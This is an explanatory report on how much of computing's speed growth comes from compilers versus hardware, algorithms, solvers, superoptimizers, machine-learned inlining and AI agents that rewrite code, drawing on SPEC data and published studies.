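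*Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) gives two reasons that accelerators, chips built for one kind of work such as neural networks, outperform general-purpose processors. One instruction controls many calculations, so the chip does more arithmetic for each access to memory. Accelerators also use less of their circuitry and energy to determine which operations to run next.

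This hardware has no single growth rate to compare with the SPEC figures, because the gain depends on how much of a program can run in parallel and whether someone has rewritten it to do so. Hardware has continued to improve much faster than 9% a year for programs that train neural networks, but the table above is the better guide for a compiler or a database query running on one core.

### The gap in 1998 and now

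In the 1990s, hardware doubled single-thread speed about every 1.7 years. Compilers took 18 years by Proebsting's estimate, so hardware achieved about eleven doublings for every one from compilers. Today hardware takes about eight years, and compilers take 39 years according to the best cross-version test, which compares Clang 8 with Clang 20. That is about five hardware doublings for every one from compilers.

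The gap between hardware and compiler gains has narrowed entirely because hardware gains have slowed. In the larger cross-version tests, compiler gains were roughly 1–2% a year in the 2000s, 2010s and 2020s. If compilers had also improved at the Clang rate in the 1990s, the ratio of hardware to compiler gains then would have been about 24 to one.

Scott wrote that anyone who wanted only performance would do much better with the next generation of hardware than with the next generation of compilers. When processors improved by 52% a year, replacing a six-year-old one made a program about twelve times faster. At 9% a year, it makes the program about 1.7 times faster. Replacing a six-year-old version of Clang makes it about 1.11 times faster and requires rebuilding and testing the program. The new processor still gives the larger speedup, but upgrading the compiler is now worth considering as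 an alternative.

Had the sixth edition's 3.5% been right, hardware would have been improving more slowly than the 3.9% that Proebsting claimed for compilers.

### Why the two shares can't be separated cleanly

All these hardware rates come from SPEC scores, which depend on the compiler as well as the processor. Vendors usually test a new processor with a recent compiler, so some of the growth they report comes from better compilers.

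With automatic parallelization, the compiler divides some of a program's loops among several cores, so a score meant to measure one program's speed also benefits from the extra cores. The fastest SPEC integer results since 2007 have all used it, according to the sixth edition. Leaving out all such results would have removed every Intel Core i3, i5 and i7, so *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* instead excludes the six programs that seemed to benefit most. Keeping them would have raised most CPU 2006 scores by up to 25%.

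Compiler gains can be large for a single program. On one Intel processor design, scores for the quantum simulator libquantum rose 18-fold over time with no change to the hardware. Libquantum is one of the twelve integer programs in CPU 2006, so an 18-fold gain raises their geometric mean by 27%. That is more than a year of growth at the 2003–2011 rate, and someone who compared only the scores would have credited it to the processor.

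New instructions create a different problem. Stockfish's time fell from 196 seconds to 105 when GCC 14 could use every instruction on a recent Intel chip. Suppose an older chip and an older compiler both lack the newest instructions:

| | Old compiler | New compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 196 seconds | 196 seconds |
| New chip | 196 seconds | 105 seconds |

If the user buys the chip first, the chip appears to contribute nothing, and the later compiler upgrade appears to make the program 1.87 times faster. If the user upgrades the compiler first, the whole gain appears to come from the chip. Neither way of dividing the gain is more correct, because the gain requires both upgrades. The table ignores everything else that the new chip and compiler would improve.

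Some processor designs also depended on compilers from the start. In the 1980s, RISC (reduced instruction set computer) designs replaced complicated instructions with a small set of simple ones that the hardware could execute quickly. The idea came partly from experiments by John Cocke and his colleagues, who changed their research compilers to use only the simple instructions of an existing IBM design and found that programs ran up to three times faster on it. RISC designs also needed buyers who could move their software to a new instruction set. According to the seventh edition, this had become easier because programmers had almost stopped writing in assembly language, which was possible only because compilers were good enough.

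The textbook estimates that by 2003, better processor design had made the fastest processors 7.5 times faster than improvements in chip technology alone would have. The estimate compares performance growth of 52% a year with the 35% a year expected from chip technology. The 52% comes from SPEC scores, which also reflect compiler improvements. If compilers contributed 3.9% a year over the 17 years to 2003, they account for a factor of 1.9, which leaves a factor of 3.9 for processor design.

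Intel and Hewlett-Packard's Itanium, a 64-bit processor meant to replace the x86 line, relied on compilers even more heavily. Most processors of the time determined in hardware which instructions they could execute simultaneously, but Itanium's compiler had to decide this in advance and group the instructions accordingly. This worked well for floating-point programs with regular loops. Integer programs were harder, because a compiler can't easily predict which way a program will branch or how long it will wait for data from memory. Itanium performed poorly on them, and a 64-bit version of x86 succeeded instead. One could accurately blame either the chip's designers or the compiler writers for Itanium's low scores.

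Having the compiler schedule instructions in advance suits accelerators better than general-purpose processors, since accelerator programs have few unpredictable branches. Hennessy lists this among the ways accelerators save on control circuitry, so their speed also depends on compilers.

### What hardware variables explain

Researchers might still be able to estimate the hardware's share statistically from a large set of results. In *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024), Wang, Furman and colleagues analysed about 15,000 SPEC integer speed scores from 1995 onwards. They converted the scores to a common scale using machines that had scores on two successive suites.

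Average clock rates rose from 319 MHz for machines tested on the 1995 suite to 2,219 MHz on the 2000 suite, then reached only 2,571 MHz on the 2017 suite. The average number of cores rose from 1 to 16.5. On recent machines, clock rate is a poor predictor of the score, and machines with high clock rates are among both the fastest and the slowest. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to attribute the growth in scores after 2000 to any single hardware feature.

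In a regression on the number of cores and whether the tester had used automatic parallelization, each extra core was associated with a score about 3% higher, and automatic parallelization with a score nine times higher. The regression left out clock rate because it overlapped too much with the other variables.

The ninefold speedup associated with the compiler setting in the regression mostly reflects the difference between old machines and new ones, including every improvement in caches, memory, processor design and compilers. This is because the regression doesn't include the year of the test, and by the 2017 suite, 99.93% of machines used the setting. The result shows how hard it is to separate compiler gains from hardware gains.

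The researchers also fitted a curve to the average score over time. The score's doubling time on this curve was 17 months at the end of 1999, 36 months in early 2007 and 66 months in late 2020, and they projected 78 months for 2027. A doubling time of 66 months is growth of 13% a year, slightly above the other recent estimates. The curve also implies that speed doubled in six months in 1996, but only because the formula is always steepest near its starting date.

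Next, they tried to predict individual scores from the number of cores, clock rate, cache size and threads per core. They trained this model on the earliest fifth of the CPU 2017 results and tested it on the rest. Its typical error was about 20%, as much as compilers add in eleven years at the rate measured in the Clang test. The model could therefore predict scores well without revealing anything about compiler progress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix hardware and software effects, and they suggest that future work isolate the software's share and examine Proebsting's law.

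### Splitting a tenfold gain

Nobody has directly measured the compilers' share of the gains in published scores, so the practical alternative is to assume a yearly rate for compiler gains and calculate what is left for hardware. If a SPEC score rises tenfold in a decade, as the average desktop's did after 1992, its total growth is 10^(1/10) − 1, or 25.9% a year.

If compilers contributed 1% a year, they made programs 1.01^10 = 1.10 times faster over the decade. Hardware must then have supplied the rest of the tenfold speedup, a factor of 10 / 1.10 = 9.1, or 24.6% a year. If compilers contributed 4% a year, they made programs 1.48 times faster, and hardware made them 6.8 times faster, or 21.1% a year.

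A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, of which compilers account for 0.14 at 1% a year and 0.57 at 4%.

The second tenfold gain took the average desktop about 20 years, and the same compiler rates make up a larger share of it:

| Total gain | Compilers' yearly rate | Compilers' factor | Hardware's factor | Compilers' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times in 10 years | 1% | 1.10 | 9.1 | 4% |
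| 10 times in 10 years | 4% | 1.48 | 6.8 | 17% |
| 10 times in 20 years | 1% | 1.22 | 8.2 | 9% |
| 10 times in 20 years | 4% | 2.19 | 4.6 | 34% |

Even at Proebsting's rate, compilers supplied only about a sixth of the growth when his law was new. At the same rate, they would have supplied about a third of it since then, because overall growth has slowed.

The method can also be used to check the rates. At the sixth edition's estimate of 3.5% a year, scores would rise by a factor of 1.41 in a decade. Compilers improving at 4% a year would by themselves have raised scores by a factor of 1.48, so the hardware would have had to become slower. The two rates therefore can't both be right for the same set of scores.

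The 1–2% found in cross-version tests is probably too low for published SPEC scores, though, because vendors tune their own compilers for these programs and libquantum's 18-fold gain counts in full towards the average. Users whose software has no loop like libquantum's got none of that gain, so the 1% rows are closer to their actual gain.

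## Why do compilers gain less than better algorithms and rewritten programs?

A compiler can change how a program works, but the program must still produce the same results. A programmer can replace the method, rearrange the data or accept a slightly different answer, and the largest speedups come from changes like these. In the two decades to 2020, software for one class of planning problems became about 50 times faster on the same hardware. At the rate measured in the Clang test, better compilers would have made programs 1.4 times faster over the same period.

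### What a compiler has to preserve

Bubble sort sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping any two neighbours that are out of order. For a million numbers, it makes about 500 billion comparisons. Quicksort picks one number, moves everything smaller to one side of it and everything larger to the other, then does the same within each side. It makes about 25 million comparisons on average, one twenty-thousandth as many.

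No mainstream compiler turns bubble sort into quicksort. An optimizer can make each comparison faster, but the program still makes about 500 billion of them to sort a million items. If optimization made bubble sort 8 times faster, about the average that Scott measured for floating-point programs, it would still take roughly 2,500 times as long as an unoptimized quicksort.

To replace the algorithm, a compiler would first have to recognize that the loops sort a list, and programmers write sorts in many different ways. It would then have to prove that quicksort always gives the same result, but it doesn't. If a program sorts customer records by city, bubble sort leaves customers from the same city in their original order, but quicksort may not. The programmer may not care about that order, but nothing in the code shows that.

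Compilers do replace a few very simple algorithms. Clang, for example, can replace a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n with a formula. The compiler can prove that the two give the same answer for every n.

Programmers also have information that isn't in the source code. Suppose a program multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 255, by a weight that it reads from a file. C does this arithmetic with 32-bit integers, so a common vector instruction handles eight pixels at once. If a programmer knows that no weight exceeds 200, then no product exceeds 51,000, so they can use 16-bit integers and handle sixteen pixels at once. The compiler can't make this change because the file might contain larger weights.

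A compiler usually can't change the layout of data either, because code in other files may depend on where the data is. Vendors' compilers rearranged the records in art and libquantum, but this is safe only when the compiler can see all the code that uses them. A programmer can change the layout more freely. C stores a matrix row by row, while the usual way of multiplying two matrices reads the second one column by column, jumping through memory. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* first copies the second matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, which makes the program about 30% faster, even counting the time spent copying.

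### A search with only seconds to spend

A compiler has little time to search for the fastest version of a program, even among versions that give the same results. In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr describe a compiler as facing a set of intractable search problems with very little time to solve them. Choosing the best instructions for a piece of code is one such problem. LLVM 11 took only 1.35 seconds to compile Kapoulkine's 8,500-line library at -O2. A compiler rarely has enough time to make even all the changes that are obviously worthwhile.

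A compiler applies its optimizations in a sequence of passes, each of which searches the code for one kind of improvement. The passes affect each other, so their order matters, and finding a good order is known as the phase-ordering problem. Twenty passes can run in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them all at a millionth of a second each would take about 77,000 years. Compiler developers therefore settle on one order that works well for most programs.

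Optimizations can interfere with each other even within one pass. This is a shortened version of an example from Lopes and Regehr, where `^` combines the bits of two numbers:

```c
unsigned p = -a, q = -b;
return (p - q) ^ (p + q);
```

The code performs five arithmetic operations. By ordinary algebra, `p - q` equals b − a and `p + q` equals −(a + b), so the compiler could calculate either one without `p` and `q`. Whether that saves anything depends on whether it does both:

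| Rewrites | Operations |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| `p - q` only | 5 |
| `p + q` only | 6 |
| Both | 4 |

If the compiler rewrites only one of them, it still has to calculate `p` and `q` for the other. A compiler that made only immediately beneficial changes would therefore never reach four operations. LLVM makes both changes on the assumption that the leftover calculations will become unnecessary, which is correct here. But in a similar function that also stores the two negated numbers in memory, the same approach increases the number of operations from three to four.

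Lopes and Regehr suggest trying all possible rewrites provisionally and keeping only those that help as a group. This would work within one pass, but coordinating several passes is harder. They also say that some optimizations, such as vectorization, speed up one kind of program and slow down another, and that a compiler has no principled way to tell which kind it is compiling. Compiler developers also spend much of their time on other work, such as fixing bugs, supporting new languages and processors, and responding to hardware security flaws like Spectre and Meltdown.

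### From Python to tuned C

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that transistors can't get much smaller, so future gains in computing speed will have to come mainly from software, algorithms and hardware design. Their best-known example is multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Schardl, a coauthor of the paper, uses a longer version of it in an MIT course (*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, 2023).

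These are the steps of the course version. Each program adds one change to the program before it, or replaces part of it.

| Program | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous step | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times | Programmer, by changing language |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 times | Programmer, by changing language |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 times | Programmer |
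| Optimization flags | 54.6 | 3.3 times | Compiler |
| Loops divided among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 times | Programmer |
| Blocking | 1.79 | 1.7 times | Programmer |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 1.4 times | Programmer |
| Compiler vectorization | 0.70 | 1.9 times | Compiler |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 times | Programmer |

The first program takes nearly six hours and the last takes less than half a second, about 54,000 times faster. All ten do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. According to course notes from UC Riverside, the Python program reaches less than a thousandth of 1% of the machine's peak speed. It falls short because it spends time interpreting the code, waits for memory, and leaves most of the processor idle.

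Changing the order of the loops helps because the program then reads the second matrix along its rows instead of down its columns. Some compilers can make this change themselves, since it affects neither the results nor the stored data. Divide-and-conquer splits the matrices into quarters, then splits the quarters, until the pieces fit in the processor's smallest and fastest cache.

The two compiler steps made the program about 6 times faster, and the programmer's steps made it almost 9,000 times faster. Measured in doublings, the compiler supplied about a sixth of the gain. This understates what compilers contributed, because Java and C owe much of their advantage over Python to compilation. Counting the moves to Java and C as well raises the compilers' share to more than two-fifths. But somebody still had to rewrite the program in another language, and the final version is much longer and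 harder to maintain than the Python one.

Matrix multiplication is an extreme case because it has very regular loops and a lot of arithmetic that can run in parallel. Programs such as compilers and databases have much less room for this kind of tuning. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains from software to be uneven and sporadic, and to diminish as programmers explore each computation more thoroughly.

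### Planning problems

The tuned matrix program still does all the original arithmetic. A better algorithm can avoid most of it. The best evidence on how much better algorithms speed up programs comes from solvers, which are programs that solve a general class of mathematical problems.

A linear program is a problem of finding the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of constraints, for example how much of each product a factory should make with limited materials. In a mixed-integer linear program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline schedules, which makes the problem much harder. A solver typically starts by solving the problem without the whole-number rule. Wherever the solution has a fraction that should be a whole number, the solver splits the problem into branches, for example one with at most three aircraft and one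 with at least four.

For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. They estimated the hardware gain separately by running old solver code on both a Pentium III and the modern machine.

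| What changed, about 2001 to 2020 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20 times | 4.6 years |
| Linear programming solvers | about 9 times | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer solvers | about 50 times | 3.5 years |

For mixed-integer problems, the software improved faster than the hardware, by about 22% a year. The largest speedups came from reducing the number of branches. On a problem called bell5, an old solver on the old computer examined 687,056 branches in 411 seconds, and a new solver on the new computer examined 915 in 0.03 seconds. A compiler can speed up the work on each branch, but it can't eliminate the 686,000 unnecessary branches.

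The 50-fold gain includes some help from compilers and hardware. The new solvers could use eight processor cores and newer instructions, and their vendors presumably built them with newer compilers. Koch and colleagues checked the compiler's effect using a routine for network problems in one of the solvers, CPLEX. The routine seems unchanged between the 2000 and 2019 versions, since both take the same number of steps. The two versions ran equally fast on the same machine, and the researchers concluded that the compiler's impact "seems small".

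This effectively compares compiler versions nearly two decades apart, a longer span than any in the earlier sections. At the Clang rate, the newer version should have been about 1.4 times faster. But the comparison covers a single routine whose speed depends heavily on memory speed, which compilers have little influence over.

### Problems that the old solvers couldn't solve

The 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both old and new solvers could finish within 24 hours. In the newest of the three problem collections, the old solvers failed to finish 149 of 240 problems within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149.

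There is no sensible speedup for a problem that the old solver never finished. If the researchers had counted each failure as taking exactly the time limit, the average speedup would have been 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. With a heavy penalty for failures, it could have exceeded 8,000-fold.

Running the same solver faster does little for the hardest problems. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so making those solvers 12 times faster would have added only 14 problems to those they could solve in two hours. No compiler upgrade comes close to a 12-fold speedup.

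Other estimates of solver progress are much larger. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the solver company Gurobi, showing a software gain of about 3.5 million times for mixed-integer problems between 1990 and 2019. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) warns that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed a similar benchmark covering 21 years, and had an incentive to show large progress. Berthold, one of Koch's three co-authors, also works for a solver vendor, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers have tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems. Their estimate is more cautious because it leaves out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish.

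The gains are also irregular. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021) reports that version 8.0 of SCIP, a solver developed by academic researchers, was 17% faster than version 7.0 on mixed-integer problems, and 52% faster on those that took more than 1,000 seconds. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports that version 9.0 was only 1% faster than 8.0 overall, though it solved 19 more of the 785 test problems. Bug fixes cancelled part of the gain, as can also happen in compilers.

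### Old software on new machines, and new software on old ones

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested whether hardware or software had improved SAT solving more over 20 years. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer, and three from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

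The table gives the average number of problems the three solvers completed and, in brackets, the number that at least one of them solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| New solvers | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new computer. Both groups solved 124 problems when each could use its best solver for each problem. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

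New hardware alone added 27 solved problems to the original 53, and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138 (bottom right of the table). Some new solvers may depend on modern hardware. MapleSat19, which had won a solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers did better. By contrast, the oldest solver, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

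The test can't isolate the compiler's contribution because the researchers compiled most of the solvers, old and new, with recent versions of GCC. The old solvers therefore benefited from about two decades of compiler improvements without any change to their algorithms, but the newer ones still solved many more problems on the same machine.

### Most algorithms don't improve like this

Solvers may not be typical, since researchers study them closely because they have improved so much. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and grouped the algorithms into 113 families. The algorithms in a family all solve the same problem, so bubble sort and merge sort belong to the same one.

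They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. For bubble sort, the number grows with n², so a list ten times longer takes a hundred times as many steps. For merge sort, it grows with n log n, so the same list takes only a little more than ten times as many. The size of an improvement therefore depends on n:

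| Size of input (n) | Median family's yearly gain | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Some of these algorithms were already as good as mathematically possible, while others may have received little attention. But 14% of the families had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Most of these began with an algorithm that took exponential time, meaning that each added element multiplied the work, and later got one that did not. For example, in 1971 alone, researchers cut the time needed to find the best arrangement of items in a search tree from exponential to n log n.

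Algorithms also improve in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, over a period that in some cases spans 80 years. A family's yearly rate of improvement therefore averages these few steps over long stretches in which nothing changed.

The survey's measure can overstate or understate what users gain. Some improvements exist only in theory, such as a 1990 method of multiplying matrices that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented because it is slower at any practical size. Among the families whose individual steps they could count, they found this kind of hidden overhead unusual. The measure also leaves out some practical gains. Quicksort doesn't count as an improvement on bubble sort because its worst case also grows with n², although programmers use it because it is much faster in practice. Mixed-integer solvers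 can likewise become 50 times faster on practical problems without any improvement in the worst case. The families with "little to no improvement" may therefore include some whose programs have become much faster.

### Small gains everywhere, or large gains in one place

Compilers give small gains to nearly every program, and users only have to recompile to get them. A better algorithm can give a far larger gain, but only on a single problem. Suppose a program spends 5% of its time in a mixed-integer solver. Replacing a 2001 solver with a 2020 one makes that part 50 times faster and cuts the total running time by 4.9%. Rebuilding the program with Clang 20 instead of Clang 8 cuts it by about 10%, assuming the 11% average gain in the Clang test. Replacing the solver saves more time only if the old one takes more than about a tenth of the running time.

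Libraries blur this distinction. A programmer who uses a commercial solver or a matrix library gets its new algorithms by installing a new version, which takes about as much effort as upgrading a compiler. But a program with its own bubble sort doesn't benefit from decades of sorting research until a programmer, or now an AI agent, notices the bubble sort and replaces it.

An algorithm's speedup often depends on having a lot of data, but a compiler's doesn't. To sort ten numbers, bubble sort makes 45 comparisons and quicksort makes about 24. For a list that short, turning on the optimizer, which made Scott's integer programs 3.3 times faster, is likely to help more than changing the algorithm.

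## What have automated search and machine learning added?

A compiler has only seconds to look for a faster version of a program. A separate tool can search for hours or days and produce something the compiler can apply quickly, such as a new rewrite rule or a better way of deciding when to use existing rules. In the tests described here, such tools made whole programs a few percent smaller. AI agents have achieved far larger speedups since 2025, but by rewriting one program at a time.

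### Superoptimizers

Much of an optimizer's work is replacing short pieces of code with faster equivalents. The Go compiler, for example, has a rule that replaces `x ^ (x ^ y)` with `y`, because XORing a number with `x` twice gives back the original number. Compiler developers write most of these rules by hand. According to *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, the part of LLVM that applies them had grown to 30,000 lines of C++ by 2018, and one random-testing campaign had found more bugs there than in any other LLVM file.

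A superoptimizer finds optimization rules by searching. It takes a short piece of code, tries alternatives and keeps the most efficient one that always gives the same result. The idea goes back to at least 1979, when a researcher named Fraser described a tool that simulated pairs of neighbouring instructions and replaced each pair with a single instruction where it could.

Lopes and Regehr use this C expression as their example, where `x` is a 32-bit integer that can be negative:

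```c
((x << 31) >> 31) + 1
```

The first shift moves the lowest bit of `x` to the top and discards the rest. The second moves it back down and fills the other positions with copies of it, so the result is 0 if the bit was 0 and −1 if it was 1.

| Step | x = 6 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of x | 0 | 1 |
| `x << 31` | 0 | −2,147,483,648 |
| `>> 31` | 0 | −1 |
| `+ 1` | 1 | 0 |

The whole expression gives 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. `~x & 1` does the same with two operations instead of three, by flipping every bit of `x` and keeping only the lowest.

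Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM, finds this rewrite using a solver that is related to the SAT solvers in the previous section but can also reason about computer arithmetic. The search might start with one test value, x = 6, for which the original code gives 1. The simplest candidate that fits is the number 1. The solver looks for a value of x where this candidate is wrong and finds 7. The next candidate, `7 - x`, is right for both 6 and 7, but the solver finds that it fails for 0. The candidate after that, `~x & 1`, is right for all three values, and the solver proves that it is right for every value of x.

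The proof matters because one input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and code with two inputs has far too many combinations to test. Some superoptimizers skip the proof and only compare the old and new code on test inputs, which can be much faster but sometimes yields a wrong rule. One tool, by Bansal and Aiken, used quick tests to reject the obviously wrong candidates and ran the solver only on those that passed.

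### From a discovery to a rule

Souper's discovery covers only 32-bit numbers and the constants 31, 31 and 1, so it does not apply to the same idiom in 64-bit code, where both shifts are by 63. Lopes and Regehr replaced the constants with symbols and used another tool to work out when the rewrite is valid. Both shifts must be one less than the number of bits, and the number added must be 1.

A 2018 proposal would turn the search for new compiler optimizations into a loop. The compiler compiles a large collection of real programs, and a superoptimizer searches the output for code that could be more efficient. Other tools generalize each discovery into a rule and check it. The rule joins a list written in a simple notation, and a generator uses the list to produce part of the compiler. The improved compiler then compiles the programs again, and the superoptimizer looks for optimizations it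 still misses.

The search is slow, but only the compiler's developers have to run it. Users get a compiler with more rules, which barely slow compilation if the generator works well. Profile-guided optimization, by contrast, has to be repeated for each program.

The loop would also save labour. Without it, developers find missed optimizations by reading compiled code and looking for waste. They have to keep doing so because newer languages that use LLVM, such as Rust and Julia, produce patterns that nobody tuned LLVM for.

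### What superoptimizers have gained

Lopes and Regehr report that Souper made Clang about 3 MB (4.4%) smaller, mostly because it is good at finding code that can never run. Compiling with Souper took about 10% longer than an ordinary -O3 build once Souper had stored the results of its searches. The stored results from compiling LLVM's 3.5 million lines of C++ took up 362 MB of memory.

They call the compile-time test preliminary, and neither figure is a speedup. Large speedups from Souper would be surprising, because in 2018 it couldn't handle loops, memory reads, vector instructions or arithmetic on fractional numbers, which is where scientific programs spend most of their time.

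Souper does well on idioms that programmers can write in several ways. Many processors can rotate a number's bits with one instruction, moving those that fall off one end to the other. C has no operator for this, so programmers combine two shifts, and compilers can recognize the usual version. C also doesn't define a shift by the full width of a number, so programmers need a slightly longer version when the rotation distance may be zero, and compilers generally missed that one. Souper recognizes such variants because the solver works only from what the code calculates, however the programmer wrote it.

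Earlier results were mixed. The GNU superoptimizer found instruction sequences for IBM's RS/6000 that the machine's architects hadn't known about. But in a blog post from about 2010, Regehr called the results of a superoptimizer for x86 "not very impressive", because it had mostly rediscovered known optimizations. He guessed that a stronger one could replace about half of LLVM's optimizations. Even if he was right, the main benefit would be less code for LLVM's developers to maintain, since a program runs no faster when a machine-made rule replaces an equivalent handmade one.

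### Learning when to inline

Lopes and Regehr distinguish between hard problems, where a mistake makes the compiled program wrong, and soft problems, where a mistake only makes it slower or larger. They recommend solvers for the hard problems and machine learning for the soft ones.

Inlining is a typical soft problem. It never changes the program's result, but it can make the program larger, by adding copies of a function, or smaller, if the copies simplify well and the compiler can delete the original. LLVM ordinarily estimates how big a copy will be after simplification and compares the estimate with a threshold. Developers had adjusted the estimate and the threshold by hand for years.

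In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, used a small neural network to make this decision. They believed they were the first to fully integrate machine learning into a complicated part of a production compiler. For each function call, the network takes 11 numbers describing the call and its surroundings and outputs yes or no. The code that does the inlining is unchanged, so a bad decision can waste space but can't break the program.

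Nobody knows the right inlining decision for a given call, so the researchers couldn't train the network on correct examples and used two trial-and-error methods instead. The policy gradient method has the compiler make some inlining decisions at random, then makes the network more likely to repeat decisions from runs that produced smaller programs. The evolution strategies method makes many slightly altered copies of the network, compiles with each, and moves the network towards the copies that did best.

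The networks were trained on a Google search application with more than 28,000 modules. The table shows how much smaller each network made that application compared with LLVM's -Oz setting, which aims for the smallest possible code.

| Training method | Size reduction | Machines or threads in parallel | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 4.95% | 100 | about 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 3.74% | 488 | about 60 hours |
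| Evolution strategies, deeper network | 5.94% | 488 | about 150 hours |

The deeper network used about 60 times as much computation as policy gradient and gained one more percentage point. Across all the programs tested, the best reduction was 7%.

The networks also reduced the size of programs they had never trained on, including Clang and SPEC CPU 2006 programs. Four months later, after both the applications and LLVM had changed, they still produced smaller code than -Oz, though sometimes by a smaller margin. If the networks needed retraining for every program, they would be about as inconvenient as profile-guided optimization.

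Trofin and colleagues trained for size rather than speed because size is easy to measure exactly. Training for speed would mean timing a program after each trial, which is slow and noisy. Memory layout alone can change a measured speed by several percent, as much as the whole gain they were looking for. For later work on speed, they planned to base the network's reward on an estimate instead, such as the number of instructions executed plus a measure of how much code has to fit in the cache. A network trained that way can only be as good as the estimate, and compilers have always lacked accurate estimates of running time.

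In the same post from about 2010, Regehr had predicted that the benefits of machine learning in compilers would always be "low-grade". He argued that a compiler with enough time could try inlining a function, see whether it helped, and undo it if not. A size reduction of up to 7% fits his prediction fairly well. But that approach works only if users will wait for the trials. MLGO's network adds only about 1% to compile time because the slow trials happened during training. A superoptimizer's rule similarly stores the result of a search that would take too long in an ordinary build.

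### A C compiler written by agents

Superoptimizers and learned heuristics improve an existing compiler. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported an attempt to have AI agents write a whole one, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Working for two weeks without internet access, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

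The compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one small part of the x86 kernel build.

Carlini writes that even with all its optimizations turned on, the agents' compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimizations turned off. He gives no timings, but earlier figures allow a rough estimate. Optimization made Kapoulkine's shape-simplifying and decompression algorithms 2.3 and 4.1 times faster with LLVM 11. If GCC gains about as much, programs from the agents' compiler would run at less than half, and perhaps less than a quarter, of the speed they reach with GCC at -O2.

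Carlini's account of the project suggests a reason. He stresses that agents work on whatever the tests check, so the tests have to be nearly perfect. His tests checked whether compiled programs worked. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, for example, he had GCC compile most of the files and their compiler the rest. This showed which files their compiler got wrong. He put one agent in charge of producing efficient code, but towards the end new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

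The gap between the agents' compiler and LLVM also shows in their size. The agents' entire compiler is about three times as long as the part of LLVM that applies small rewrites, and LLVM as a whole had 3.5 million lines in 2018. Chris Lattner reviewed the agents' code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", according to programmer Simon Willison's blog.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether AI can advance compiler optimization, since the agents were reproducing decades-old techniques and didn't match them. It does show how quickly the models were changing. Carlini had given earlier models the same task, and Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, though it couldn't compile any large real project. Anthropic has since released several newer models, including Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so his result describes what agents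 could do early that year.

### Agents that rewrite one program

Agents have done much better at speeding up a single program. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The agent rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the final version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives these averages:

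| Who optimized the code | Speedup over the starting code | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3 times | 1.6 |
| Skilled human, in 4 to 8 hours | about 4 times | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 52 times | 5.7 |

In one year the models went from slightly below a skilled person to almost four doublings above one. At the rate measured in the Clang test, compilers would need about 220 years to make programs 52 times faster.

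That comparison is between very different things, though. Compiler gains are averages over many programs whose source code nobody changed, while Anthropic's figure is for one program that the agent was free to rewrite. Like any programmer, the agent could use a different method, and its version only had to pass a fixed set of checks.

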